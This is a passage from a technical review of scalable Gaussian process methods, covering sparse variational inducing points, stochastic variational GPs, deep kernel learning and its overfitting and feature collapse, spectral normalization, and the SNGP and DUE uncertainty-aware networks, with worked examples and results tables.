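In the example, each data point has residual variance 0.63, so the penalty is (0.63 + 0.63)/0.2, or about 6.3 nats (units of natural logarithm). The bound is −1.79 − 6.32 = −8.11, which is 5.4 nats below the exact value of −2.74. This gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the approximate posterior to the exact one, which measures how much they differ and is zero only when they are identical. *On Sparse Variational Methods and the Kullback-Leibler Divergence between Stochastic Processes* (Matthews, Hensman and colleagues, 2016) proves that this divergence compares distributions over whole functions, so it covers predictions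 at every input, not only at the training points.

Since log p(y) does not depend on Z, raising the bound by moving the inducing points can only bring the approximation closer to the exact posterior. Adding a point never lowers the bound, and with a point on every training input the penalty is zero and the approximation is exact. In an extended version of the paper, *Variational Model Selection for Sparse Gaussian Process Regression*, Titsias fitted 200 one-dimensional data points with 15 inducing points and reached a bound of −55.571, while the true maximum of log p(y) was −55.565. With the data cut to 20 points and still 15 inducing points, the variational fit matched the exact GP, but DTC's mean ran through the noisy measurements and FITC's fitted noise variance was almost zero.

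The altered models sometimes predict better. On three larger regression datasets, FITC almost always had the best negative log-likelihood, and on one of them (abalone, with 3,133 training points) it beat the exact GP. Titsias attributes this to FITC's input-dependent noise, which suits data whose noise level varies. Such a score is evidence that FITC's model suits the data, but it doesn't show that FITC approximates the exact GP well.

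### Minibatches and class labels

The bound still needs a pass over all N points at every optimisation step, because maximising over q(u) in closed form ties the observations together. Hensman, Fusi and Lawrence (2013), in *Gaussian Processes for Big Data*, kept q(u) explicit, as a Gaussian with mean m and covariance S, and optimised m and S by gradient steps. Write $a_i = K_{ZZ}^{-1}k_Z(x_i)$. Under q, the value f(x_i) is Gaussian with mean $a_i^\top m$ and variance $r(x_i) + a_i^\top S a_i$, so the bound becomes

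$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\mathcal{N}(y_i \mid a_i^\top m,\, \sigma^2) - \frac{r(x_i) + a_i^\top S a_i}{2\sigma^2}\right] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(u)\,\|\,p(u)\big)$$

This is a sum over data points, so a random batch of B points, rescaled by N/B, gives an unbiased estimate. One step takes time of order BM² + M³, regardless of N. With a million data points, 1,000 inducing points and batches of 1,000, that is about 2 × 10⁹ operations, compared with 10¹² for one evaluation of the full bound. The two bounds are equal at the best m and S.

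The method is now known as the stochastic variational GP. Hensman and colleagues tested it on the prices of 75,000 apartments in England and Wales, predicted from latitude and longitude. With 800 inducing points, the mean squared error on log prices was 0.43, compared with 0.50 to 0.52 for exact GPs trained on random subsets of 500 to 1,200 apartments. One drawback of gradient steps is that their learning rates need tuning. Hensman and colleagues did this by hand and ended with a rate 1,000 times larger for q(u) than for the kernel parameters. Cheema and Rasmussen (2023), in *Integrated Variational Fourier Features for Fast Spatial Modelling with Gaussian Processes*, also point out that for Gaussian noise, gradient steps learn q(u) slowly even though the full-data bound gives the optimal q(u) in closed form.

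There is no closed form for class labels, so Hensman, Matthews and Ghahramani (2014), in *Scalable Variational Gaussian Process Classification*, replaced the bracketed terms with the average of log p(y_i | f(x_i)) over the Gaussian q(f(x_i)). With two classes this is a one-dimensional integral per data point, which a weighted sum over a few fixed values approximates closely. They had first tried taking the regression bound and then adding the labels. Even with an inducing point on every training input, this gave an answer much like the Laplace approximation. They dropped it because they regard the Laplace approximation as relatively ineffective for GP classification.

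With K classes, the integral is over K logits and can be estimated by sampling them. If each class has its own covariance S, storage also grows with K. For 1,000 inducing points, S has about half a million distinct entries, so 1,000 classes require storing about 500 million numbers.

Prediction is the same in both settings:

$$v(x) = r(x) + k_Z(x)^\top K_{ZZ}^{-1}\, S\, K_{ZZ}^{-1} k_Z(x)$$

Far from the inducing points, $k_Z(x)$ goes to zero, so the second term vanishes and r(x) rises to k(x, x). A fitted model consists of Z, m, S and the kernel parameters, so the training data are no longer needed. In *A Partitioned Sparse Variational Gaussian Process for Fast, Distributed Spatial Modeling*, Grosskopf, Rumsey and colleagues (2025) use this to summarise climate simulations that produce more output than a supercomputer can save to disk. They split 48,602 values from one time step into 400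 regions and fit a separate GP with 5 to 20 inducing points in each. Models fitted separately to adjacent regions disagree at the shared border, so each model also trains on an occasional batch from the regions next to it.

### Inducing points as features

The subset of regressors is Bayesian linear regression, just like the random Fourier method. Factorise $K_{ZZ} = LL^\top$ and define the M features

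$$\phi(x) = L^{-1}k_Z(x), \qquad \text{so that} \quad \phi(x)^\top\phi(x') = q(x,x')$$

Each inducing-point feature is a combination of bumps centred on the inducing points, whereas a random Fourier feature is a wave that extends over the whole space. The bumps are near the data, so M of them usually describe the posterior better than M random cosines. They also fade to zero away from the data, which is why the subset of regressors is so overconfident at x = 3.

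The variational posterior consists of these M features plus the residual term. The residual term prevents variance starvation far from the data, but random Fourier features cannot use this correction. According to *Variational Fourier features for Gaussian processes*, the residual term also means that no model with finitely many weights can reproduce the variational posterior.

The protection does not extend to inputs near the inducing points, where r(x) is close to zero. Suppose the example has ten measurements at each of −1 and 1, with the noise variance still 0.1. The exact variance at 0 is then 0.36, because we have learned f(−1) and f(1) almost perfectly but f(0) only indirectly. The variational variance at 0 is 0.013, because twenty data points make the weight on the single feature nearly certain and the residual there is zero. A poorly placed or very small set of inducing points can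 therefore make the same model overestimate uncertainty at the data and underestimate it between them.

### How many inducing points are enough

Whether this happens depends on the total residual variance at the training inputs, $t = \sum_i r(x_i)$. Burt, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2019), in *Rates of Convergence for Sparse Variational Gaussian Process Regression*, proved that if the outputs really come from the model, the KL divergence averaged over those outputs satisfies

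$$\frac{t}{2\sigma^2} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_y\big[\mathrm{KL}\big] \;\le\; \frac{t}{\sigma^2}$$

So the penalty in Titsias's bound also measures the error to within a factor of two. In the example, the limits are 6.3 and 12.6 nats, and the average error is 9.6. The lower limit also shows that no fixed M is enough as N grows, because with the inducing points fixed, t grows in proportion to N, even if all the data fall in one short interval.

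How fast M has to grow depends on the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. With the best possible M features, t is the sum of all but the M largest eigenvalues. If one draws a set of M inducing points from the training inputs with probability proportional to the determinant of $K_{ZZ}$, which favours well-spread sets, t is on average at most M + 1 times that sum.

For an RBF kernel and normally distributed inputs, the eigenvalues shrink geometrically. For example, if the inputs are one-dimensional with a standard deviation of three length scales, each eigenvalue is 0.72 times the one before, so the eigenvalues after the Mth add up to about 0.72ᴹ of the total. With a noise variance of 0.1, the theorem guarantees an average KL divergence of at most 0.005 using 56 inducing points for a thousand observations and 78 for a million. When the divergence is that small, the approximate mean is within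 a tenth of a posterior standard deviation of the exact mean at every input, and the approximate variance is within about 17% of the exact variance.

For d input coordinates, M of order (log N)ᵈ is enough. The required growth also depends on smoothness. For the Matérn-3/2 kernel, which has rougher sample functions, the guarantee in one dimension needs M to grow slightly faster than √N. The follow-up, *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression* (2020), shows that, conversely, the KL divergence in certain cases stays large unless M grows quickly enough with N.

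The power d limits the theorem's use for deep networks. With a million data points, the natural logarithm is 13.8. Its fifth power is about 500,000, and its sixth is 7 million, more than the number of data points. A network's feature vector has several hundred coordinates, so the theorem gives no useful bound. This is a worst case for inputs that spread out in every direction. The features of a trained network may cluster or lie close to a much lower-dimensional surface, in which case far fewer points could be enough, but the theorem can't be used to check this.

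However, a fitted model can be checked directly. Burt and colleagues describe an upper bound on log p(y), also due to Titsias, which adds t to the noise variance in the data-fit term and omits the penalty. Computing it also takes time of order NM². In the example, the upper bound is −1.07, so the KL divergence is at most 7.0, and its true value is 5.4. When the upper and lower bounds are close, the sparse model is close to the exact GP. The usual practice of adding points until the lower bound stops improving is a weaker check, because that bound can level off while it is still far from log p(y).

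The number of inducing points matters more than their positions, provided the initial positions are sensible. Hensman and colleagues used k-means cluster centres in the apartment model, and Cheema and Rasmussen think optimising the positions further is usually not worth the extra computation.

### What too few points do to the fit

In practice the kernel parameters are learned too, and the penalty affects them. Titsias showed that at a maximum of the bound the noise variance equals the average squared misfit plus the average residual variance. In the example, with the kernel held fixed, the estimated noise variance would be at least 0.63, when the true value is 0.1. A longer length scale also reduces the penalty: raising ℓ from 1 to 2 lowers the residual variance at each data point from 0.63 to 0.22. So a model with too few inducing points tends to treat real structure as noise and fit a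 smoother function than the exact GP would. Some epistemic uncertainty is then relabelled as aleatoric, and an application that looks for reducible uncertainty will miss it.

FITC errs the other way. Its input-dependent noise can account for points that lie off the curve, so the estimated σ² shrinks, sometimes to almost zero. Bauer and colleagues compared the two on a simulated robot-arm dataset with 32 input coordinates, 7,168 training points and 40 inducing points. Only four of the coordinates mattered:

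| Method | Estimated noise (standard deviation) | Test error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact GP on 2,048 of the points | 0.196 | 0.209 |
| FITC | 0.004 | 0.212 |
| Variational, random start | 1 | 0.979 |
| Variational, kernel parameters frozen at first | 0.278 | 0.276 |
| Variational, started from the FITC solution | 0.213 | 0.212 |

When started from random values, the variational model attributed nearly all the variation to noise and learned almost nothing. When started from FITC's solution, it stayed near the right length scales and corrected the noise estimate. The bound was also much higher at the good solution than at the bad one, so Bauer and colleagues attribute the failure to the optimiser and recommend the variational method with careful initialisation and restarts. This only partly reassures me about deep networks, where the features move during training and nobody has an exact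 GP on a subset to compare with.

 

### Grids and Fourier inducing variables

Most of the computation above goes into the NM² products between data and inducing points, and two lines of research avoid them. Andrew Gordon Wilson and Hannes Nickisch's KISS-GP (2015) puts the inducing points on a regular grid and interpolates each kernel value from the few grid points nearest to the input. The N × N kernel matrix becomes approximately $W K_{ZZ} W^\top$, where each row of W has only a few non-zero entries. On a regular grid, $K_{ZZ}$ depends only on the offsets between points, so fast Fourier transforms can multiply by it in time of order M log M. An iterative solver then needs time linear in N, and M can even exceed N. But a grid with ten points per coordinate has 100 points for d = 2 and 10 billion for d = 10. KISS-GP therefore suits only inputs with few dimensions, unless the grid is thinned,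 as in sparse-grid variants.

The other line of work replaces the function values in u with other linear summaries of f, such as weighted integrals, which are also jointly Gaussian with f. Fourier coefficients of f are an attractive choice because they are independent. Over an infinite domain, though, each has infinite variance, and Cheema and Rasmussen show that conditioning on finitely many of them gives no information about f.

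*Variational Fourier features for Gaussian processes* solves this by restricting the waves to a finite interval and replacing the ordinary integral with an inner product built from the kernel itself. The covariance between f(x) and the mth inducing variable is then the mth sine or cosine evaluated at x, which does not depend on the length scale. With Gaussian noise, a single pass over the data is therefore enough even when learning the length scale, unlike with random Fourier features. The method fitted 4 million points in a few minutes on a laptop.

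Their construction works for Matérn kernels in one dimension and extends to more dimensions through sums or products of such kernels, which excludes the RBF kernel. Cheema and Rasmussen instead average the Fourier transform of f over small cells of frequencies. This covers the RBF kernel and most other stationary kernels but requires some numerical approximation. After one pass over the data, each optimisation step takes time of order M³. They target spatial data with two to four coordinates, because the number of frequency cells, like the number of grid points, grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

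## How learned features can spoil the uncertainty

Random Fourier features and inducing points both rely on distances between inputs, and these distances mean little for raw data such as images. Shifting a CIFAR-10 photograph one pixel to the side can change most of its 3,072 pixel values without changing what it shows, and a GP with an RBF kernel on pixels could treat the shifted copy as unfamiliar. A standard kernel also has only a few adjustable parameters. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) points out that a GP with such a kernel mostly smooths the data and cannot learn a representation of it.

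The usual solution is to compute a feature vector h(x) with a neural network and apply the kernel to that:

$$k_{\text{deep}}(x, x') = k\big(h(x), h(x')\big)$$

The GP's uncertainty grows with distance in feature space, so its quality depends on the features. If the network gives an image unlike the training data the same features as a training image, the GP returns the same mean and variance for both. More random features or inducing points can't fix this, because the exact GP would also return identical predictions.

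### Training the network and the GP together

In 2007 Salakhutdinov and Hinton pretrained a network to supply features to a GP, then fine-tuned it on the marginal likelihood. Calandra and colleagues dropped the pretraining in 2016. That year Wilson, Hu and colleagues used KISS-GP's grid of inducing points to scale the approach, which they named deep kernel learning (DKL). The network's weights become kernel parameters, and gradient ascent on the marginal likelihood adjusts them together with the length scale, amplitude and noise.

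Two later variants handle class labels by maximising the ELBO on minibatches. Stochastic variational DKL keeps the inducing points on a grid, while GPDNN (Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2017) first reduces the features to 25 dimensions and then allows the inducing points to move freely in that space. Both start from a network pretrained with an ordinary output layer.

Early researchers expected the marginal likelihood to prevent overfitting on its own, because its log-determinant term penalises flexibility. This penalty works for a kernel with three parameters, but Ober and colleagues showed that it can fail for a kernel with thousands.

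### Why the objective favours features that lie close together

Write the kernel matrix as $a^2R$, where R holds the correlations between training points, and let $A = R + (\sigma^2/a^2) I$. The log marginal likelihood is then

$$-\frac{1}{2a^2}\,y^\top A^{-1}y \;-\; \frac{N}{2}\log a^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\log\det A \;-\; \frac{N}{2}\log 2\pi$$

Holding A fixed and setting the derivative with respect to $a^2$ to zero gives $a^2 = y^\top A^{-1}y/N$. At this value the first term, the data fit, equals −N/2 for any kernel. Ober and colleagues conclude that differences between trained kernels come from the other terms. They argue that $a^2$ cannot shrink much without spoiling the fit, so the main way to raise the objective is to shrink log det A. The determinant falls as the training points become more correlated, and a flexible network can correlate them by moving their features closer together.

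Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, object that the best $a^2$ depends on the kernel. Substituting it back leaves

$$-\frac{N}{2}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\,y^\top A^{-1}y\right) - \frac{1}{2}\log\det A + \text{const}$$

so a term that measures fit is still there. They add that if the log-determinant really dominated, an ordinary RBF kernel would always learn a huge length scale, and standard GP fits would look almost like straight lines.

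The algebra is right, but it doesn't remove the problem. For two noise-free points with correlation ρ, raising ρ from 0 to 0.99 adds 2.6 nats to the objective if both outputs are 1, and subtracts 2.6 nats if the outputs are 1 and −1. The fit term therefore does penalize merging points that have different outputs. A length scale can't pull together only the points with the same output, because it rescales all distances by the same factor. A network can do this because it can move each point separately.

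With four or more noise-free points, a network could map every input to its own output value and then shrink all the features towards one spot. The determinant would fall too fast for the fit term to offset, so the likelihood would grow without limit. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) give an informal proof of a similar result in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. They show that the marginal likelihood has no upper limit if the network can place data points arbitrarily close together, but note that a real network's limited capacity stops this from happening in full. With class labels, the likelihood can't grow without limit because the log probability of a set of labels never exceeds zero, though merging points with the same label still raises the likelihood.

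These arguments concern training points, whereas feature collapse occurs when the network maps unfamiliar inputs onto the features of familiar ones. The training objective does not depend on unfamiliar inputs, so it does not penalize a network for discarding every direction irrelevant to the training outputs. An unfamiliar input that differs from a training point only in those directions then gets the same features as that point. Van Amersfoort and colleagues show this with two Gaussian blobs as the classes and a grid of unrelated points around them. An unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a line, and a grid point that had been far from both classes ended up among the training features.

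They also trained on CIFAR-10 images and tested how well the uncertainty picked out SVHN house numbers. On a VGG-19 network, stochastic variational DKL had an AUROC of 0.498, about chance, even though its accuracy was 93.6%. GPDNN on the same network had 0.876. On a Wide ResNet with the constraint described below, both reached about 0.96. But the Wide ResNet has residual connections and VGG-19 doesn't, so the comparison changes both the architecture and the constraint and doesn't show which one helped.

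### How much deep kernels overfit

Ober and colleagues first tried exact DKL on 200 noisy points in one dimension, using a network with two hidden layers of 100 and 50 units and two output features. The data came from a GP with an RBF kernel, and a plain GP fitted them smoothly. The deep kernel produced a jagged curve with large swings outside the data, and its correlations were close to 1 across the input range. The same network trained on squared error overfitted much less. Across five random starts, the data-fit term settled near −100, as the −N/2 result predicts, but the final likelihoods and fitted curves varied widely.

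On five standard regression datasets with 506 to 45,730 points, training on the full dataset at every step also overfitted badly, in most cases worse than the plain network. Minibatches reduced the overfitting on every dataset except Kin40k, while reaching a lower objective. On the Boston housing data, the log marginal likelihood per point was 2.47 with full batches, and the ELBO per point was 0.47 with minibatches. Ober and colleagues conclude that deep kernels work in practice because minibatch noise regularises them, not because the marginal likelihood is a good guide.

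They then tested this on images by changing the batch size. One task was predicting age from 23,708 photographs of faces, and the other was CIFAR-10 classification. In each they pretrained a ResNet-18, fitted a GP to its frozen features, and finally trained the GP and the network jointly. For comparison, they trained the plain network for the same number of extra epochs. The test NLLs, without data augmentation, were:

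| Task | Batch size | Plain network | GP on frozen features | GP and network trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face age | 100 | 53.7 | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| Face age | 200 | 48.5 | 5.4 | 10.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 2.30 | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 2.88 | 1.07 | 1.45 |

With the larger batches, joint training did worse than keeping the network fixed. On the face data, its ELBO rose from 1.03 to 1.43 while its test NLL more than doubled. The face results are noisy, with standard errors over three runs as large as 4.8, but on CIFAR-10 the standard errors are about 0.01 for both GP models. With data augmentation, the methods ranked in the same order on both tasks at the larger batch size.

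Even so, a deep kernel beat the plain network in every row. The evidence that a deep kernel can do worse than ordinary training comes from the one-dimensional example and the regression datasets. For images, the only such evidence is a comparison with the original network before the extra epochs. The image results do show that a higher ELBO is no evidence of better predictions once the network's weights are among the parameters.

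To avoid this overfitting, Ober and colleagues prefer to average over the weights instead of optimising them. On the one-dimensional data, they sampled the network weights and GP parameters with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients of the full-data likelihood to explore the posterior. The overfitting disappeared, and the uncertainty outside the data was even larger than the plain GP's. This method doesn't scale to images, so for those they used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds scaled Gaussian noise to minibatch gradients and keeps samples of the weights along the way. The deep kernel's test NLL on the faces fell to −0.42 (a density can exceed 1, so NLL can be negative for regression). On CIFAR-10 it was 1.11, with an ECE of 0.13, compared with 1.89 and 0.18 for a plain network sampled in the same way. But prediction requires storing many networks and running a forward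 pass through each, which loses the main attraction of a GP layer.

Wilson and colleagues accept that the marginal likelihood can be a poor guide to generalisation, and list remedies that need less computation: pretraining and freezing the network, weight decay, or maximising the probability of part of the data given the rest. They report that the last of these improves deep kernels, especially on small datasets. In their reply, they dispute the explanation of the overfitting but include no new experiments on it.

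### Why a prediction should fade to uniform

All of these remedies reduce overfitting on the training distribution. Liu and colleagues begin their argument for distance awareness with inputs outside that distribution. They split the input space into the region that the training data cover and the rest. Because the true label probabilities outside the covered region could be anything, they look for the prediction with the best worst-case expected score.

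For log loss the answer takes a few lines. Any prediction over K classes gives some class a probability of at most 1/K. In the worst case that class is always the true one, so the loss is at least log K. The uniform prediction loses exactly log K whatever the truth is, and no other prediction can guarantee as little. With ten classes this is 2.30, while a prediction that puts 90% on one class risks at least 4.5. Liu and colleagues prove the result for a family of strictly proper scores that includes log loss and the Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities). The best overall prediction is then a mixture:

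$$p(y\mid x) = p(y\mid x, \text{familiar})\,P(\text{familiar}) + \frac{1}{K}\,P(\text{unfamiliar})$$

The proof makes strong assumptions. It takes the model's predictions on familiar inputs as given, and assumes that labels on unfamiliar inputs are adversarial and that all classes are equally different in meaning. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier trained to recognize trucks is given a pickup truck. Labeling it a truck is sensible, and a uniform prediction would discard useful knowledge. They also say that if test inputs always come from the training distribution, distance to the decision boundary is a suitable measure of uncertainty.

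The formula also requires the probability that an input is familiar, which is not a distance. Liu and colleagues call distance awareness a necessary condition, but they connect the two with an informal argument that a model needs some measure of distance to estimate familiarity. The theorem doesn't specify which distance to use, and choosing one is the hardest part for images and text.

### Keeping distances through the network

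A GP layer with an RBF kernel approaches the uniform prediction when h(x) is far from the training features. To extend this to x itself, h must not shrink large distances to almost nothing. Liu and colleagues ask for a bi-Lipschitz condition, which limits how far h can shrink or stretch any distance:

$$L_1\, d(x, x') \;\le\; \|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\le\; L_2\, d(x, x'), \qquad 0 < L_1 < L_2$$

The lower bound rules out collapse, and the upper bound stops tiny changes in the input, such as pixel noise, from moving the features far.

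Residual networks make a lower bound possible because each block computes $h_l(x) = x + g_l(x)$, a copy of its input plus a correction. Suppose the correction is α-Lipschitz, meaning that it never changes by more than α times the change in its input. The triangle inequality gives

$$\|x - x'\| \le \|h_l(x) - h_l(x')\| + \|g_l(x) - g_l(x')\| \le \|h_l(x) - h_l(x')\| + \alpha\|x - x'\|$$

so a block keeps at least a fraction 1 − α of every distance. By the same reasoning it stretches distances by at most 1 + α. With L − 1 blocks in a row, the constants are $L_1 = (1-\alpha)^{L-1}$ and $L_2 = (1+\alpha)^{L-1}$. For α = 0.9 they are:

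| Residual blocks | Lower constant | Upper constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 13 |
| 12 | 10⁻¹² | 2,213 |

With twelve blocks, the bound guarantees three length scales between the features of two inputs only if the inputs are at least 3 × 10¹² length scales apart. This is a worst case in which every block shrinks the same difference as much as it can, and trained networks may do much better, but the guarantee is practically useless. Reducing α to 0.1 raises the lower constant for twelve blocks to 0.28, but the blocks then barely change their input.

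Spectral normalization enforces the limit on α. For a block $g(x) = a(Wx + b)$ with ReLU activation a, the Lipschitz constant is at most the largest singular value of W. At each training step the algorithm estimates this value, $\hat\lambda$, by power iteration (repeatedly multiplying a vector by W and its transpose), and then sets

$$W \leftarrow \begin{cases} c\,W/\hat\lambda & \text{if } \hat\lambda > c \\ W & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

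If the largest singular value is 3 and the chosen bound c is 0.95, every weight in the matrix is multiplied by about 0.32. One power iteration per training step is enough to estimate the largest singular value, because the weights change slowly. The method adds little computation, and both networks in the next section, SNGP and DUE, use it.

### Where the guarantee fails

The proof needs c below 1. Liu and colleagues used c = 0.95 for a language model, but 6 for image classifiers and 10 for a genomics model, because tighter bounds on convolutional layers reduced accuracy. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose 3 for the same reason. When c is above 1, the correction can cancel the copied input completely, and the lower bound disappears.

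Batch normalization weakens the limit further. It divides each channel by its standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned scale, so it can stretch distances by the largest ratio of scale to standard deviation. In 15 Wide ResNets trained in the ordinary way, van Amersfoort and colleagues found ratios as high as about 12, and 95% of the channels had a ratio above 1. A convolution with its Lipschitz constant held to 0.95, followed by such a layer, could have a combined constant of 11. SNGP normalizes only the convolutions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also normalize the batch normalization scales, but their estimate of the Lipschitz constant for convolutions larger than 1 × 1 is only a lower bound.

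Downsampling is a more basic obstacle. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that no function from a higher-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one can be bi-Lipschitz. A Wide ResNet turns 3,072 pixel values into 640 features, so some images that are far apart must have almost identical features. From any image, there are directions in which a small step of length ε changes the features only by order ε². Many such steps can cover a large distance in pixel space while the features hardly change. Using a version of this procedure that needs less computation, Smith and colleagues found such pairs of images in trained networks.

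Smith and colleagues also suggest why the method might work anyway. A downsampling layer amounts to an ordinary convolution followed by dropping pixels, which destroys fine detail but keeps coarse structure, where most of the energy in natural images lies. They prove that if α is below 1 and low frequencies dominate the difference between two images, a residual block preserves a fraction of their low-frequency distance, and that part survives downsampling.

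They checked the key step, that each correction shrinks low-frequency distances, on small networks trained on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. With c below 1, it held in every case they tested, even though the images often failed to meet the proof's condition. With c = 6, it held in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the block, and with no spectral normalization in 86% to 100%. Ordinary training therefore already produced most of the property, so this test gives little evidence that a loose bound is what preserves distances. Inserting low-pass filters between the blocks removed the low-frequency collapsed pairs but greatly reduced accuracy.

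Liu and colleagues respond that strict distance preservation is impossible and probably undesirable, since a classifier has to discard some information and a very tight bound pushes each block towards copying its input. They treat c as a setting to tune, and recommend the smallest value that keeps the original accuracy. They also cite work showing that random projections can roughly preserve the distances among a finite set of points, even after a large reduction in dimension. This doesn't conflict with the proof by Smith and colleagues, which covers all possible inputs.

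Even a network that preserved pixel distances perfectly might not preserve differences in meaning. Shifting an image by one pixel can change its pixel values a lot without changing its meaning, while adding "not" to a sentence changes the text only slightly but reverses its meaning. Liu and colleagues reply that a bound in terms of surface distance still implies a looser bound in terms of distance in meaning. If two inputs differ in meaning by up to ten times their surface distance, the constant in the lower bound shrinks by a factor of ten. This argument holds for any finite distortion, but the constant was already tiny. The bound also doesn't ensure that the inputs with the most unfamiliar meaning get the highest uncertainty.

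They suggest data augmentation and pretraining as stronger ways to learn a meaningful distance, since both teach the network which changes matter. In their experiments with the language model BERT, they applied spectral normalization only to a single dense layer near the output, because they found that pretraining had already made the transformer layers good at preserving distances. They also found that constraining those layers further might harm accuracy and calibration.

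## SNGP and DUE, two networks with a Gaussian process output layer

SNGP and DUE are residual networks with spectral normalization in which a Gaussian process (GP) replaces the last layer. Both return a prediction and an uncertainty from one forward pass. SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), which Liu and colleagues published in 2020 and revised in 2022, approximates the GP with random Fourier features. DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), from van Amersfoort and colleagues, uses inducing points instead.

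### Training SNGP

Take a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, which turns each image into d = 640 features. An ordinary network multiplies these by a 640 × 10 matrix of trained weights to get ten logits. SNGP puts D = 1,024 random cosines in between:

$$\phi(x) = a\sqrt{2/D}\,\cos\big(W h(x)/\ell + b\big), \qquad \text{logit}_k(x) = \phi(x)^\top\beta_k$$

W and b hold the random frequencies and phases, which stay fixed, so training adjusts only the output vectors β_k and the network underneath. Because the features are cosines, the norm of φ(x) is at most a√2. A logit therefore can't exceed a√2‖β_k‖ however large h(x) gets, whereas the logits of a dense layer can grow without bound.

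Training is ordinary gradient descent on minibatches, with a penalty on the size of the output vectors:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^N \log p(y_i \mid x_i) + \frac{\tau}{2}\sum_k \|\beta_k\|^2$$

Here and below, τ is the prior precision (one over the prior variance) of each output weight. In the 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues, τ is a variance in the prior and the training loss, where the penalty is ‖β‖²/(2τ), but a precision in the formula for the posterior. The two definitions agree only at τ = 1, the value assumed in the 2020 version.

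The minimum of this loss gives the centre of the Laplace approximation, and the curvature there gives its covariance. For two classes with a single logit, the second derivative of −log p(y) with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. The logit is linear in β, so the precision matrix of β is

$$P = \tau I + \sum_{i=1}^N p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$$

In the last epoch, the program sets P to τI and adds each batch's contribution. After the last batch, it inverts P once. With 1,024 features, P takes 4 megabytes at four bytes per entry, and the inversion takes about 10⁹ operations.

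Strictly speaking, the network should stay frozen during that epoch, so that P describes the same features the finished network computes. Liu and colleagues found that freezing it made no significant difference, probably because the features have mostly settled by then. The resulting uncertainty covers only β and treats the network's other weights as known.

They also point out that the Laplace approximation becomes exact as data accumulate. This is true of the model with 1,024 features, but it doesn't reduce the gap between that model and the GP, which causes variance starvation. Their argument that SNGP's mean goes to zero and its variance to the maximum far from the data calls for similar caution, because it assumes that the kernel vanishes with distance, and the finite-feature kernel doesn't.

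### From variance to probability

For a new input, SNGP computes the logits and the variance v(x) = φ(x)ᵀP⁻¹φ(x), and then shrinks the logits:

$$p(y \mid x) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\text{logit}(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda\, v(x)}}\right)$$

This is the mean-field approximation to the average of the softmax over Gaussian logits, and λ is usually π/8. Suppose two classes have logits 4 apart, which an ordinary softmax turns into 98% confidence:

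| Variance v(x) | Logits divided by | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 98% |
| 1 | 1.18 | 97% |
| 20 | 2.98 | 79% |
| 100 | 6.35 | 65% |

Every logit has the same divisor, so the correction doesn't change the predicted class or the accuracy. It resembles temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant fitted on held-out data, except that here the divisor depends on the input. The alternative is to sample logits from the Gaussian and average the softmax outputs, which also needs only one pass through the network. Liu and colleagues found that the two methods performed similarly and reported results for the formula.

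The table also shows that the variance has to be large to matter, so the kernel amplitude a is important. Liu and colleagues choose it by minimising the NLL on a small held-out set, because a deep network fits its training data too closely for the training loss to be a useful guide. The chosen values ranged from 0.001 for genome sequences to 20 for CIFAR-10. Amplitude made little difference to out-of-distribution detection, as expected, because it multiplies every variance by the same constant.

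The other setting that needs a search is the spectral norm bound c. Liu and colleagues found the results insensitive to the length scale, which they fixed at 2, and to D between 512 and 2,048. The network can rescale its features to suit the length scale. On CIFAR-10, they changed the training schedule from the original Wide ResNet recipe's learning rate of 0.1 for 200 epochs to 0.04 for 250 epochs.

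### More than two classes

With K classes the curvature of the softmax couples the output vectors, and the full precision matrix has KD rows. For ImageNet that is about a million rows and 10¹² entries. Liu and colleagues drop the coupling between classes, which leaves one D × D matrix per class:

$$P_k = \tau I + \sum_{i=1}^N p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})\,\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$$

The 2020 version uses a separate matrix for each class. A thousand of these matrices take up 4.2 gigabytes, so for tasks with 100 or more classes the 2022 version keeps a single matrix and replaces p_ik with p*_i, the highest class probability for that training point. Sharing the matrix allows all classes to use the same divisor for a given input.

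The shared covariance is a lower bound on the class covariances, although Liu and colleagues describe it as an upper bound. No other class can have a probability above p* or 1 − p*, so p*(1 − p*) is the largest of the K weights. The shared precision is therefore at least as large as every P_k, and its inverse, the shared covariance, is no larger than any class covariance. The difference can be big for classes that the network rarely predicts. If a training image has probability 0.9 on one of 1,000 classes and the rest spread evenly, its weight is 0.09 in the shared matrix but about 0.0001 for each other class. The amplitude search can correct an error in overall scale, but not errors that differ between classes.

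### What the weights do to variance starvation

In GP regression, each training point adds φφᵀ to the precision matrix. A classifier multiplies this term by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. A point that the network predicts at 0.99 has weight 0.0099, so a million such points have the same total weight as about 9,900 regression points.

This slows down variance starvation. Suppose the data excite all 1,024 feature directions equally, as was roughly the case in the earlier example with five input coordinates. With τ = 1 and a = 1, the variance far from the data, which should be 1, is:

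| Training points | Weight 1 (regression) | All predicted at 0.99 | All predicted at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.093 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.51 |

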